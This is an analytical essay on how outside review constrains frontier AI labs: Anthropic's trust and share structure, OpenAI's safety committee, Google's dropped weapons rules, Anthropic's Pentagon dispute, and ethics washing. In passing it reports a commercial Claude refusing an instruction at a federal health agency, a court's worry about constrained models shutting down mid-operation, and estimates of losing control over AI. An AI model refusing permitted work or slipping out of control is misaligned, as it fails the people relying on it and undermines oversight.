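Christiano is unusually well qualified to disagree with OpenAI's engineers. He led the company's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, from 2017 to 2021, and later founded a nonprofit that works on it. He also advises the US government's centre for testing AI models, where he has withdrawn from all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level.

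Some readers of Christiano's statement on the forum LessWrong doubted that he would speak out. One resigned from an AI safety research community that Christiano has strongly influenced, arguing that ties to OpenAI had led researchers to behave with less integrity. Another pointed out that Christiano had never disclosed whether he signed OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when he left in 2021. Christiano confirmed that he had signed the standard agreement and said that he owns no shares in the company. He asked people to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which is also a sensible way to judge his own role. A committee member who believes the danger is real has a strong reason to oppose a release, but still needs colleagues to agree.

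### A trust that chooses directors

Anthropic's founders tried a different method, which works through the choice of directors. Anthropic explained in 2023 that becoming a public benefit corporation let its directors weigh the public interest but did not make them accountable to the public. The company created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to provide that accountability.

The trust has five seats, one of which was empty in late October 2026. Its chair at the time was Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so a trustee who wants another term needs the support of fellow trustees rather than of Anthropic's managers.

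Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, the law professor who had questioned Yoshino about Meta's Oversight Board, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' involvement might help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

The trust's main power is to choose and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong article, works out who held each seat shortly before the company listed its shares. The trust had appointed Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. Shareholders had elected Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president; and the investor Yasmin Razavi. The seventh seat, which belonged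 to the trust, had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

The empty seat mattered because the trust's appointees were now three of six directors and no longer a majority. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive broke ties, so Dario Amodei could have decided a vote that split between the trust's appointees and the other directors. The trustees had the right to a majority but went without one for at least five months. There is no sign that the board ever split this way, and the trustees may have been looking for the right person, but a release could have come before the board at any time in those months.

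### What the listing disclosed

Until October 2026, outsiders could not read the agreement that governs the trust. Yoshino and Lemos complained about this in July. On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still called the trust opaque and its terms undisclosed. Four days later, Anthropic filed the agreement with its prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public.

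The filing answered the complaint about secrecy, but it also showed how few people can enforce the agreement. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that outside shareholders can go to court over it only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep them until the case ends. Reuters, in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, put Anthropic's expected value at $1.5 trillion, so such a stake would cost at least tens of billions of dollars. The trustees, the company and the founders can also enforce the agreement. If they all chose to let the trust neglect its job, almost nobody else could make it act.

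Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also discloses that a single special share, held by a company belonging to the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. As Lichtenberg explains, new stock cannot dilute the share, and the founders can keep its votes even if they give away nearly all their other shares. If most of the founders cannot agree how to vote, the share's votes are divided in the same proportion as those of public shareholders. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

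Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Buyers cannot vote out a board that slows a release, which protects the board from the kind of pressure investors put on OpenAI's directors in 2023. The same voting structure also protects the founders from anyone who thinks they are moving too fast.

### How the company can overrule the trust

The trust has only limited control over its own four seats. If it appoints a "designated" director to one of them, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can reject the decision, which then goes to a vote of Anthropic's employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq's rules normally reserve that role for independent directors, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes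 it a "controlled company".

In a serious dispute, then, the trust and the founders could each count on choosing three directors, and employees might decide who got the seventh seat. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. OpenAI's employees decided the outcome in 2023 with no formal right to do so, and Anthropic has given its staff a formal role. Employees know far more about the company's models than Bernanke does, but they also own shares in the company and work for the founders.

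Changing the trust itself is harder. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could alter the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, an override that Yoshino and Lemos called little understood. The pre-listing charter had no such provision, so loops inferred that it must be in the trust agreement. Any change to the present structure needs substantial agreement among several parties, according to Stokel-Walker, and the trust's right to choose directors has no expiry date.

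Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once the founders leave and their special share is gone, but he thinks it looks more like "a good governance body" than one for AI safety. The trustees' careers support this view. They have worked in health, economics, security policy and physics, and none is known mainly for research on AI safety. The board will also divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms. Staggered terms make a hostile takeover harder, but they could also slow the trustees if they tried to change the board's direction through elections.

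### The trust's role in a release

The trust can block important decisions, as the Bilanz article says, but mostly indirectly. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the prospectus explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They can give advice, and Anthropic has to notify them before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. If they object, they have to act through their directors.

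Under Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the plan to release a model can go ahead. But if Anthropic wants to proceed mainly because rivals' models already pose similar dangers, so that its own would add little, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the company's Risk Report.

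A veto makes sense here because a company in a race will find that argument very tempting. But the veto takes effect only if the report relies "heavily" on the argument, and Anthropic's managers write the report. Sharma also asks who makes sure that the company has the approvals before it goes ahead. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring management to defer to the board on an ordinary release.

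### One disputed release at both companies

Suppose a lab hires two outside biologists to test a new model before release. The model scores well below the lab's threshold for helping someone make a biological weapon, but both biologists think the tests missed something and that the model is unsafe.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on the release? | Altman or a delegate, after advice from the internal Safety Advisory Group | Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
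| Who else should hear of the dispute? | The Safety and Security Committee | The board's safety and risk committee |
| Who can say no? | The Safety and Security Committee, or the company's board | The board, by majority vote |
| By when? | No published deadline | No published deadline |
| Who can remove the person who said no? | Probably the foundation's board | For directors the trust chose, generally the trust |

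At either company the biologists would report to staff, and no published rule requires the staff to pass on a dissent that leaves the score unchanged. Kolter has a right to the information that OpenAI's directors receive, but he would not learn of the dispute this way if the staff left it out of the directors' papers. The biologists could write to him themselves if their contracts allowed it.

Once the committee knew, it would have clear authority, since the memorandum covers models that have passed the company's thresholds. Its part-time members would have to decide whether to believe two biologists or OpenAI's own scientists, quite possibly with no staff of their own to advise them. They would probably begin by asking for more data, and Kolter says such requests have been enough to delay several models.

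If the committee's members ordered a halt and Altman objected, their own positions might be at risk. The committee belongs to the foundation's board, where Altman has a seat and most members also govern the company. The memorandum requires the foundation to notify California's attorney general before reducing the committee's authority, but not before replacing its members. Removing Kolter during such a dispute would look terrible, and the attorney general would surely ask why. That gives Kolter some protection, though it depends on people noticing his removal.

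At Anthropic, the biologists' objection would go to executives who had already seen a passing score. The company would not be relying on the argument about rivals, so it would not need the trust's approval. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the safety and risk committee, which oversees model safety, but the prospectus describes its role as helping with oversight rather than holding a veto. They could take the objection to the full board. On the October 2026 board, Hastings's support would only have produced a tie, which Amodei could break under the pre-listing charter, so they would have needed one more vote. The trustees could help by filling the empty seat, but perhaps not before the launch.

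Narasimhan would, however, risk less than Kolter by voting no, because the right to dismiss him ordinarily belongs to the trust, not to Amodei or the shareholders. Anthropic's outsiders are better protected from the managers they might oppose, while OpenAI's are better placed to stop a particular model.

A halt also has to last long enough to find out who was right. Sharma suggests that before approving any launch, a board should ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay, including continuing computing bills and broken promises to customers. Anthropic could apparently afford such a delay. By Mowshowitz's figures, it had $131 billion on hand in October 2026, nearly eight times its revenue for the previous quarter, and delaying one model would not stop sales of the others. But it had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, which it can pay for only if it keeps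 growing quickly. Directors who delayed a release would be unlikely to bankrupt the company, but they would have to explain to its managers why a competitor should release first.

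## Published principles and the test of a costly case

A company can also invite judgement by publishing principles that state what it will and will not do with AI. Anyone can then compare its conduct with those principles. The company doesn't choose or pay these reviewers and cannot dismiss them. But they have no right to inside information, so they can judge only conduct that becomes public, and only against principles specific enough for a company to break.

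### Rules, aims and personal pledges

An outsider can check a rule such as "We will not build X" by finding out whether the company built X. A statement of aim such as "We will weigh benefits against risks" is harder to check, because it is compatible with either building X or refusing to. To prove a breach, an outsider would have to show that managers never did the weighing or did it dishonestly, and usually only the managers know that.

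Anyone with a copy of the old text can also see which rule a company has dropped, but the company can apply a weighing test less strictly every year without changing the text.

In practice, rules and aims differ only by degree in how easily they can be checked. Most rules contain a term that somebody must interpret, and the relevant facts may be secret. A company could make an aim easier to check by showing an outside reviewer how it weighed a particular contract. Without such a reviewer, the public has to rely on the company's own account.

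An individual can make a pledge, for example never to work on a certain kind of weapon. The pledge still applies when the person changes jobs, and no employer can rewrite it. But few employees control what their company sells. If the company sells the weapon, the employee can keep the pledge only by refusing to take part, which may mean resigning.

Outsiders learn little from these promises when they are easy to keep. A company with no military customers, for example, loses nothing by ruling out weapons. They learn more when a company must turn down money or defy a government to keep its word, and several labs have faced that choice over military work.

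### Google's 2018 principles

Under Project Maven, Google's AI analysed drone footage for the US Department of Defense. Employees revolted, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Days later, on 7 June 2018, it published its AI principles. AP reported that Google had been working on a patchwork of such policies for years, but *If you don't like Google's AI principles… well, it has others* (Bicheno, 2025) describes the principles as an apparent response to the revolt.

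Google called the principles "concrete standards" that would govern its research and affect its business decisions. Seven were aims, such as being socially beneficial and avoiding unfair bias. A separate list named applications Google would "not design or deploy". It ruled out weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose" or main use was to hurt people or to "directly facilitate" their injury. It also ruled out surveillance tools that broke international norms, and anything whose purpose contravened widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

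The list of prohibitions also covered technologies likely to cause overall harm, but where there was a material risk of harm, Google would still go ahead if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

Kelleher (2018) pointed out that nobody could tell which weapons had injury as their "principal purpose", or which international norms Google meant. Project Maven's software, for example, picked out objects in drone footage. This injured nobody by itself, and whether it "directly" facilitated injury depended on what the military did with the results. Google could arguably have kept the contract without breaking the rule, though a contract to build a missile's guidance system would plainly have broken it.

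Google also allowed itself to work with militaries on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. A later copy of the text, Google's *AI Principles*, ends with a warning that the list of excluded applications "may evolve".

The rules seem to have affected at least one large decision. Later in 2018, Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and that it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required. Google might not have won the contract anyway.

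### The pledge on autonomous weapons

In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, announced the *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge*, which covers weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The signers agree that a decision to kill "should never be delegated to a machine" and promise to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons.

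More than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed by then, and the Future of Life Institute (2018) named Google DeepMind among them. WHYY's *AI innovators take pledge against autonomous killer weapons* reports that all three of DeepMind's founders also signed, and Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* says that Jeff Dean, now Google's chief scientist, did too. Some of these people had earlier signed letters asking the United Nations for new rules, but DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018) noted that the pledge was the first time they had promised anything about their own work.

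The pledge was narrower than Google's rule because it covered only weapons that work without a human decision, but it was wider in other ways. Google had promised not to "design or deploy" certain weapons, while the signers promised not to "support" the use of autonomous weapons. "Support" could cover someone who improves a general AI model that an army later puts into a weapon. The signers also described the pledge as a stopgap. They wanted governments to pass laws against these weapons and agreed to hold themselves to a higher standard because such laws did not yet exist.

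### What Google removed in 2025

On 4 February 2025, Google replaced its principles with a shorter text, *AI Principles*, which has three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The old and new versions compare as follows.

| 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|
| Proceed where likely benefits substantially exceed foreseeable risks | Kept in almost the same words |
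| Avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias | Kept, as one purpose of design, testing and safeguards |
| Test for safety and monitor systems after release | Kept in general terms, with a promise to invest in safety research |
| Offer people feedback, explanations and appeal, and keep AI under human control | "Appropriate" human oversight and feedback; no mention of explanations or appeal |
| Give notice and ask for consent when using personal data | Promote privacy and security; no mention of notice or consent |
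| Uphold scientific excellence | Kept, as rigorous use of the scientific method |
| Limit harmful uses, considering their purpose, scale and Google's own part in them | No counterpart |
| No technologies likely to cause overall harm, with an exception for large benefits | Only the weighing of benefits and risks |
| No weapons made mainly to injure people | No counterpart |
| No surveillance that violates international norms | No counterpart |
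| No technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights | Oversight and due diligence "to align with" those principles |

The last row shows that Google turned a rule into an aim. Under the old text, an outsider could establish a breach by finding a product designed to violate human rights. Google now has to have "appropriate" procedures, and it decides what is appropriate.

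Demis Hassabis and James Manyika announced the change in Google's post *Responsible AI* and gave several reasons for it. AI had grown from a niche research subject into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use. Governments and international organisations had published common standards. They also argued that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI, and that companies that share democracies' values should help build AI that "supports national security".

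The first reason is partly persuasive, because a company that sells a general model has less control over its uses than one that builds a single product. But the 2018 text had already addressed this by including the question of whether Google was supplying a general-purpose tool or something custom-made. Common standards help companies manage risks, but they are a poor substitute for a promise not to sell something. Competition between countries is the only one of the three reasons that applies directly to weapons. It explains much less about surveillance, since the old rule prohibited only surveillance that violated international norms.

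The post did not mention that Google had removed the two prohibitions, but journalists noticed because they could compare the old and new texts. Fortune (2025) reported that when AFP asked about the prohibitions, a Google spokesperson referred the agency back to the post. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, called the removal a broken promise in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025).

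Two months later, Hassabis told Time that "nothing's changed about our principles". He said the fundamental requirement had always been that benefits substantially outweigh the risk of harm, and that the world had become more dangerous. The 2018 text did include that requirement, but Google had also made promises that applied regardless of the balance of benefits and risks, and it had withdrawn two of them. Google (2026) reported that its work "continues to be guided by our AI Principles", which could be true whatever contracts it signed.

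### Anthropic's refusal

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic let the military use Claude for work it forbade ordinary customers to do, including offensive cyber operations and analysing foreign intelligence. It always prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

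In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, made a similar clause compulsory in the department's AI contracts in January 2026. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei argued in emails to the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address".

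Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a legal label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier on security grounds. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential.

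Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

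Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business and hurt its reputation while it was preparing to go public. This is the clearest case so far of a frontier lab keeping a published rule at great expense, and outsiders could verify it because the two sides argued in public and then in court.

They could verify only part of it, however. Anthropic set its limits by contract. It had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the military used Claude. The public knows that Anthropic refused to give up the limits, but neither the public nor Anthropic can easily tell whether the Pentagon obeyed them while they were in force.

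The rule also has limits. Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance covered only Americans. Amodei's case against autonomous weapons rested largely on what "today's technology" can do safely, so the company could drop that restriction once it thinks Claude is reliable enough, without contradicting anything he wrote.

### What the courts decided

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts. It won in San Francisco on 27 August. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair process. The government relied entirely on a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. They had also abandoned their main claim, that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude inside military systems. Lin overturned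 the designation challenged there and blocked the wider bans, but agreed that the Pentagon may buy its AI from any supplier it chooses. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington ruled two to one against Anthropic, upholding the designation under the second law, a 2018 act on the security of federal purchasing. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had raised the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained AI models shutting down and causing military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation.

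The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work on them, while Lin's order protects Anthropic's other business. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

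All parties in both cases accept that the Pentagon may decline to buy a product with conditions attached. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's side argued at the Washington hearing that the government could simply have done that. The courts disagree about how far the consequences of a company's refusal may go beyond losing the contract. In Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company warns that other American firms now risk punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands. If the ruling stands, a board considering whether to publish a rule on military use will have to weigh that risk.

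### What OpenAI and Google signed

OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. The company said the contract protected the same red lines Anthropic had insisted on, but Turner notes that some analysts concluded its wording left wide loopholes. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei, later named OpenAI and Google among eight companies that he said supported the military "for all lawful use cases". OpenAI and the Pentagon describe the deal differently, and each has a reason to stress what suits it. Both descriptions could be accurate if the red lines prohibit only what the law already prohibits.

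Even less is certain about Google's contract, because its terms are known from press reports of late April 2026. According to these reports, the Pentagon may use Google's AI on classified work for "any lawful government purpose", and Google must help adjust the AI's safety settings and filters at the government's request. The two sides reportedly agreed that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google reportedly has no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions.

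If the reports are accurate, the contract's wording is much weaker than Google's in 2018. Google said then that it "will not" build certain things. The contract says only what the customer "should not" do, and gives Google no say if the customer does it. Google's management defended the deal as access to commercial models on industry-standard terms, and called this a responsible way to support national security.

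Google did not break its published principles by signing, because 14 months earlier it had removed the rule that might have prevented it. But the agreement could still lead DeepMind to break the 2018 pledge, which it had signed as an organisation. If the military used Google's AI in a weapon that chose its own targets, DeepMind would have supported the use of such a weapon on any ordinary reading of the pledge. Because the work is classified, people outside the Pentagon might never find out whether this had happened.

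### Turner's proposal and resignation

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent several months trying to prevent the deal. He wrote a 25-page alternative proposal for Google to offer the Pentagon. Under its two rules, Google's AI would not select and attack targets without appropriate human control over each engagement, and it would not turn bulk data into profiles of people who were not already under investigation. A neutral auditor would verify compliance with the weapons rule.

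Turner also proposed a review body of seven senior employees appointed by the chief scientist. It could only advise, and could delay a contract by at most ten days. But Google would have to disclose any decision by its leaders to overrule the body in a yearly report to all its AI staff, and would have to give advance notice before closing it. Because the members would be insiders, this was not outside review. Turner was trying to make it hard for Google to abandon a rule quietly, as it had in 2025.

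Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Their junior colleagues looked at it first, and the senior staff never replied. Turner also wanted Jeff Dean to threaten to resign, since Dean had signed the pledge and Google could hardly do without him. Dean did sign a court brief supporting Anthropic, and was the only Google executive of his rank to do so. More than 600 employees wrote to Sundar Pichai asking him to refuse classified work. Google signed the deal anyway, without announcing it to its staff, and Turner left on 9 June 2026.

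After his own negotiations with Google failed, Hassabis concluded that a seat at the table was worth more than formal safeguards. Turner replies that Hassabis has had a seat for every one of these contracts, yet the deal contains no binding concession to employees who objected. If the seat were as valuable as Hassabis claims, Turner would expect it to have produced more. He argues that people who signed the 2018 pledge have three honest options: explain how staying is consistent with it, explain why they no longer stand by it, or quit. Otherwise, he says, everyone who deals with them will learn that their next promise means little.

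Turner admits that Hassabis may have averted something worse, and he is only guessing that Dean never threatened to leave. There is also evidence that someone at Google could still stop a weapons project. In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, and press reports based on internal records said the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review. But Google told the Pentagon that it lacked resources, so without a leak the public would not have known that ethics was involved.

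Turner's strongest point is that outsiders cannot distinguish influence that leaves no trace from no influence, even if it is real. He concludes that society needs binding contracts, independent auditors, review bodies that companies cannot quietly dissolve and, eventually, laws.

A signer might answer Turner that selling a general model without a ban on autonomous weapons is different from supporting autonomous weapons. Most of what a military does with a language model is probably paperwork and analysis. Turner thinks this excuse fails once a company has given up the power to find out how its model is used or to object. The pledge's wording does not settle the question, which is a weakness because the pledge depends on everyone being able to see when a signer has broken it.

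### Whether companies should limit armies at all

Trump objected to Anthropic on grounds of authority, writing that how the military fights "belongs to YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF", not to a company with terms of service. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, made the case more calmly. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) conceded that a company may criticise the Pentagon and decline its business. But he argued that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of a product the military depends on creates uncertainty about whether the product will work when needed.

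There is a good democratic argument against letting companies set military policy through their contracts. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off money for a weapon, but nobody elected Amodei or Hassabis. If Anthropic could set policy this way, so could a company with worse judgement. Commanders would also have to keep track of different prohibitions from each supplier.

Amodei accepted much of this. He wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and he offered to help it move to another supplier. Refusing to sell something gives a company less power than deciding how an army fights would, at least while other companies are willing to sell. Sudden failure is also less of a worry in Anthropic's case, because the company could not switch Claude off inside military systems. A model might still refuse an instruction because of its training, as a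 commercial version of Claude did at a federal health agency in 2025, but careful testing should reveal most such refusals.

The harder problem for the Pentagon's position is that legislators wrote most surveillance law before a machine could read everything a government holds about millions of people. A contract for all lawful uses therefore permits many things that no elected body has considered. People who think governments should set the limits have a reason to want Congress to do it explicitly, and until it does, a company that declines to help is not overruling the voters.

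Turner would probably agree. His proposal let Google drop its two rules if Congress passed substantial legislation on the same uses. The signers of the 2018 pledge had likewise offered their own conduct as a substitute for missing laws.

### OpenAI's promise to help a competitor

OpenAI made a more unusual promise in the Charter it published in 2018. It said it was worried that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

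OpenAI cited the promise as a reason people could trust the company. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the promise alongside the cap on investors' returns as part of a structure that "aligns our incentives with a good outcome".

The promise looks like a rule, and a very costly one, since a company that kept it would give up the race it was founded to run. But an outsider who wanted to know whether the time had come would need to answer several questions:

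- Is the other project close to AGI? The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but it names no test.
- Are its chances better than even within two years? This is a forecast, and the best evidence for it is probably inside the other lab.
- Will it get there before OpenAI? Answering this requires the secrets of both companies.
- Is it value-aligned and safety-conscious? OpenAI set no standard for either, and it could always find some fault in a rival.

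OpenAI also did not say who would make these judgements, and the words "typical" and "might" leave it free to use a different trigger. OpenAI has not stopped competing, but outsiders cannot tell from published information whether no project has met the conditions or one has and OpenAI has broken its promise.

It is not even clear whether OpenAI's promise to step aside still stands. In April, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles, none of which includes it: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The closest is an expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer give way. In June, OpenAI (2026) described its work as "guided by five core principles", which did not include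 the Charter's promise, but the Charter stayed on its website.

In his principle on adaptability, Altman promised that OpenAI would be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". Outsiders can check whether OpenAI keeps to this rule, and the first test went badly because the post introducing the new principles did not mention the old promise or say whether it had lapsed. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* observed that the adaptability principle also reserves the company's right to change course.

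There are respectable reasons to drop the promise. In 2018 OpenAI was a small nonprofit that could imagine joining someone else's project. By 2026 it had investors, a large business and several close rivals, and if two or three labs approach AGI at about the same time, it is hard to say which one the others should help. But OpenAI could have given those reasons. It could also have kept the promise and made it easier to check, by publishing a yearly estimate of how close its rivals were to AGI and letting someone outside the company judge whether any qualified. A rival that thought it qualified could still ask publicly for OpenAI's help, and OpenAI would then have to name the condition the rival had failed to meet, admit that the promise no longer held, or leave the question unanswered.

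## How outsiders can tell whether review changes anything

The effects of outside review are hard to judge, for much the same reason that nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company has kept its 2018 promise to help a competitor. A company can show that it held a review, chose distinguished reviewers and accepted most of their recommendations, but it might have made the same decisions without them.

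Review changes practice when it leads a company to make a decision it wouldn't otherwise have made, such as delaying a release, turning down a contract or repeating a test. Setting up a committee doesn't count, and neither does rewriting a policy, unless somebody then acts differently because of the new wording.

Outsiders can tell with some confidence whether review changed a decision when they know what the company wanted beforehand. Meta disagreed with its Oversight Board about removing Hun Sen's video but took it down anyway, so the board clearly changed the result. Frontier labs seldom publish what they planned before a review began. OpenAI's safety committee twice asked for a delay, for example, but outsiders can't tell how much difference the requests made without knowing the original release dates.

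A company may also have been leaning towards the reviewers' answer already, as OpenAI may have been when it shelved erotic chat. Motives are hard to determine even when a decision costs a lot. In October 2026, Dario Amodei answered a critic by listing things Anthropic had done for safety at its own expense, including strict filters against biological misuse and a delay to its Mythos model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepted that they were costly but thought that in several cases other legitimate considerations had forced the company to act as it did, sometimes in ways the public could not see.

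Approval rates are misleading too, because a company that chooses what to submit can submit only what it expects reviewers to approve. If reviewers approve everything, they may be too lenient, or the company may have kept the doubtful cases from them. The company may also have fixed its worst problems because it knew a review was coming, in which case review had a real effect even though nothing was refused. A hospital's ethics board avoids part of this problem because researchers must submit every study of a certain kind. A lab could do the same with its releases. It could also write down its plan before each review and publish it afterwards, so outsiders could see what changed.

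### Ethics washing

Critics began to accuse technology companies of ethics washing in the late 2010s, when many of them were publishing principles and appointing boards. The term means using ethical statements or bodies to look responsible or ward off regulation without changing conduct. Ben Wagner, a scholar of technology policy, argued in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018) that ethics had become the easy option for companies and governments that did not want binding law. He still saw a role for ethics, but he wanted outsiders to take part early and regularly, an independent body to oversee the process, and companies to explain what happens when their commitments conflict with the law.

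The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger belonged to a group of 52 experts who wrote AI ethics guidelines for the European Commission, and he helped draft a list of uses that Europe should never allow, such as lethal autonomous weapons. In *Ethics washing made in Europe* (2019), he wrote that members from industry had objected to the phrase "red lines", and that the final text used only "critical concerns". Metzinger could show what had changed because he had seen the earlier draft, but someone who read only the published guidelines might have thought them quite strict.

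The accusation combines two claims that need different evidence. Showing that the ethics body changed nothing at the company requires evidence about the company's decisions, while showing that it delayed or weakened a law requires evidence about legislators. A board could fail on both counts, but it could also improve a company's products while giving politicians an excuse to wait. Intent to deceive is even harder to prove, and a sincere board with no power may have the same effect as a cynical one.

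Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar, warned in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) against dismissing moral argument because companies misuse it. A practical reason to keep weak review bodies is that they can gain authority. OpenAI's safety committee did, though it owes much of its present authority to two attorneys general. DeepMind's health panel had no comparable ally when it asked for stronger protections.

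Another defence is that a company's stated principles can be useful even when it doesn't mean them. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen argued in *CSR as aspirational talk* (2013) that a gap between what a company says and what it does can push it to improve, because employees and critics can point to the difference. Google's 2018 rule against weapons worked this way for a while, but the journalists who noticed its removal could not make Google restore it. Such principles put pressure on a company only as long as it would be embarrassed to contradict or withdraw them.

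### What ethics staff told researchers

Researchers have interviewed companies' ethics staff to learn what public statements don't show. For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd interviewed such staff, whom they called "ethics owners", at Silicon Valley companies. They found that ethics owners had to work within beliefs the industry already held: that talented engineers can judge ethical questions themselves, that most problems have a technical solution, and that a company can do only as much good as the market allows. An ethics owner who accepted these beliefs could get a checklist or a training course adopted, but it was much harder to argue that the company should not build a product at all.

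Sanna Ali and colleagues used 25 interviews to examine how ethics work fails in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023). Staff responsible for AI ethics struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, and their results were hard to express in the metrics those companies used to set goals. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. These conditions made it personally risky to raise a problem, especially for people from marginalised backgrounds.

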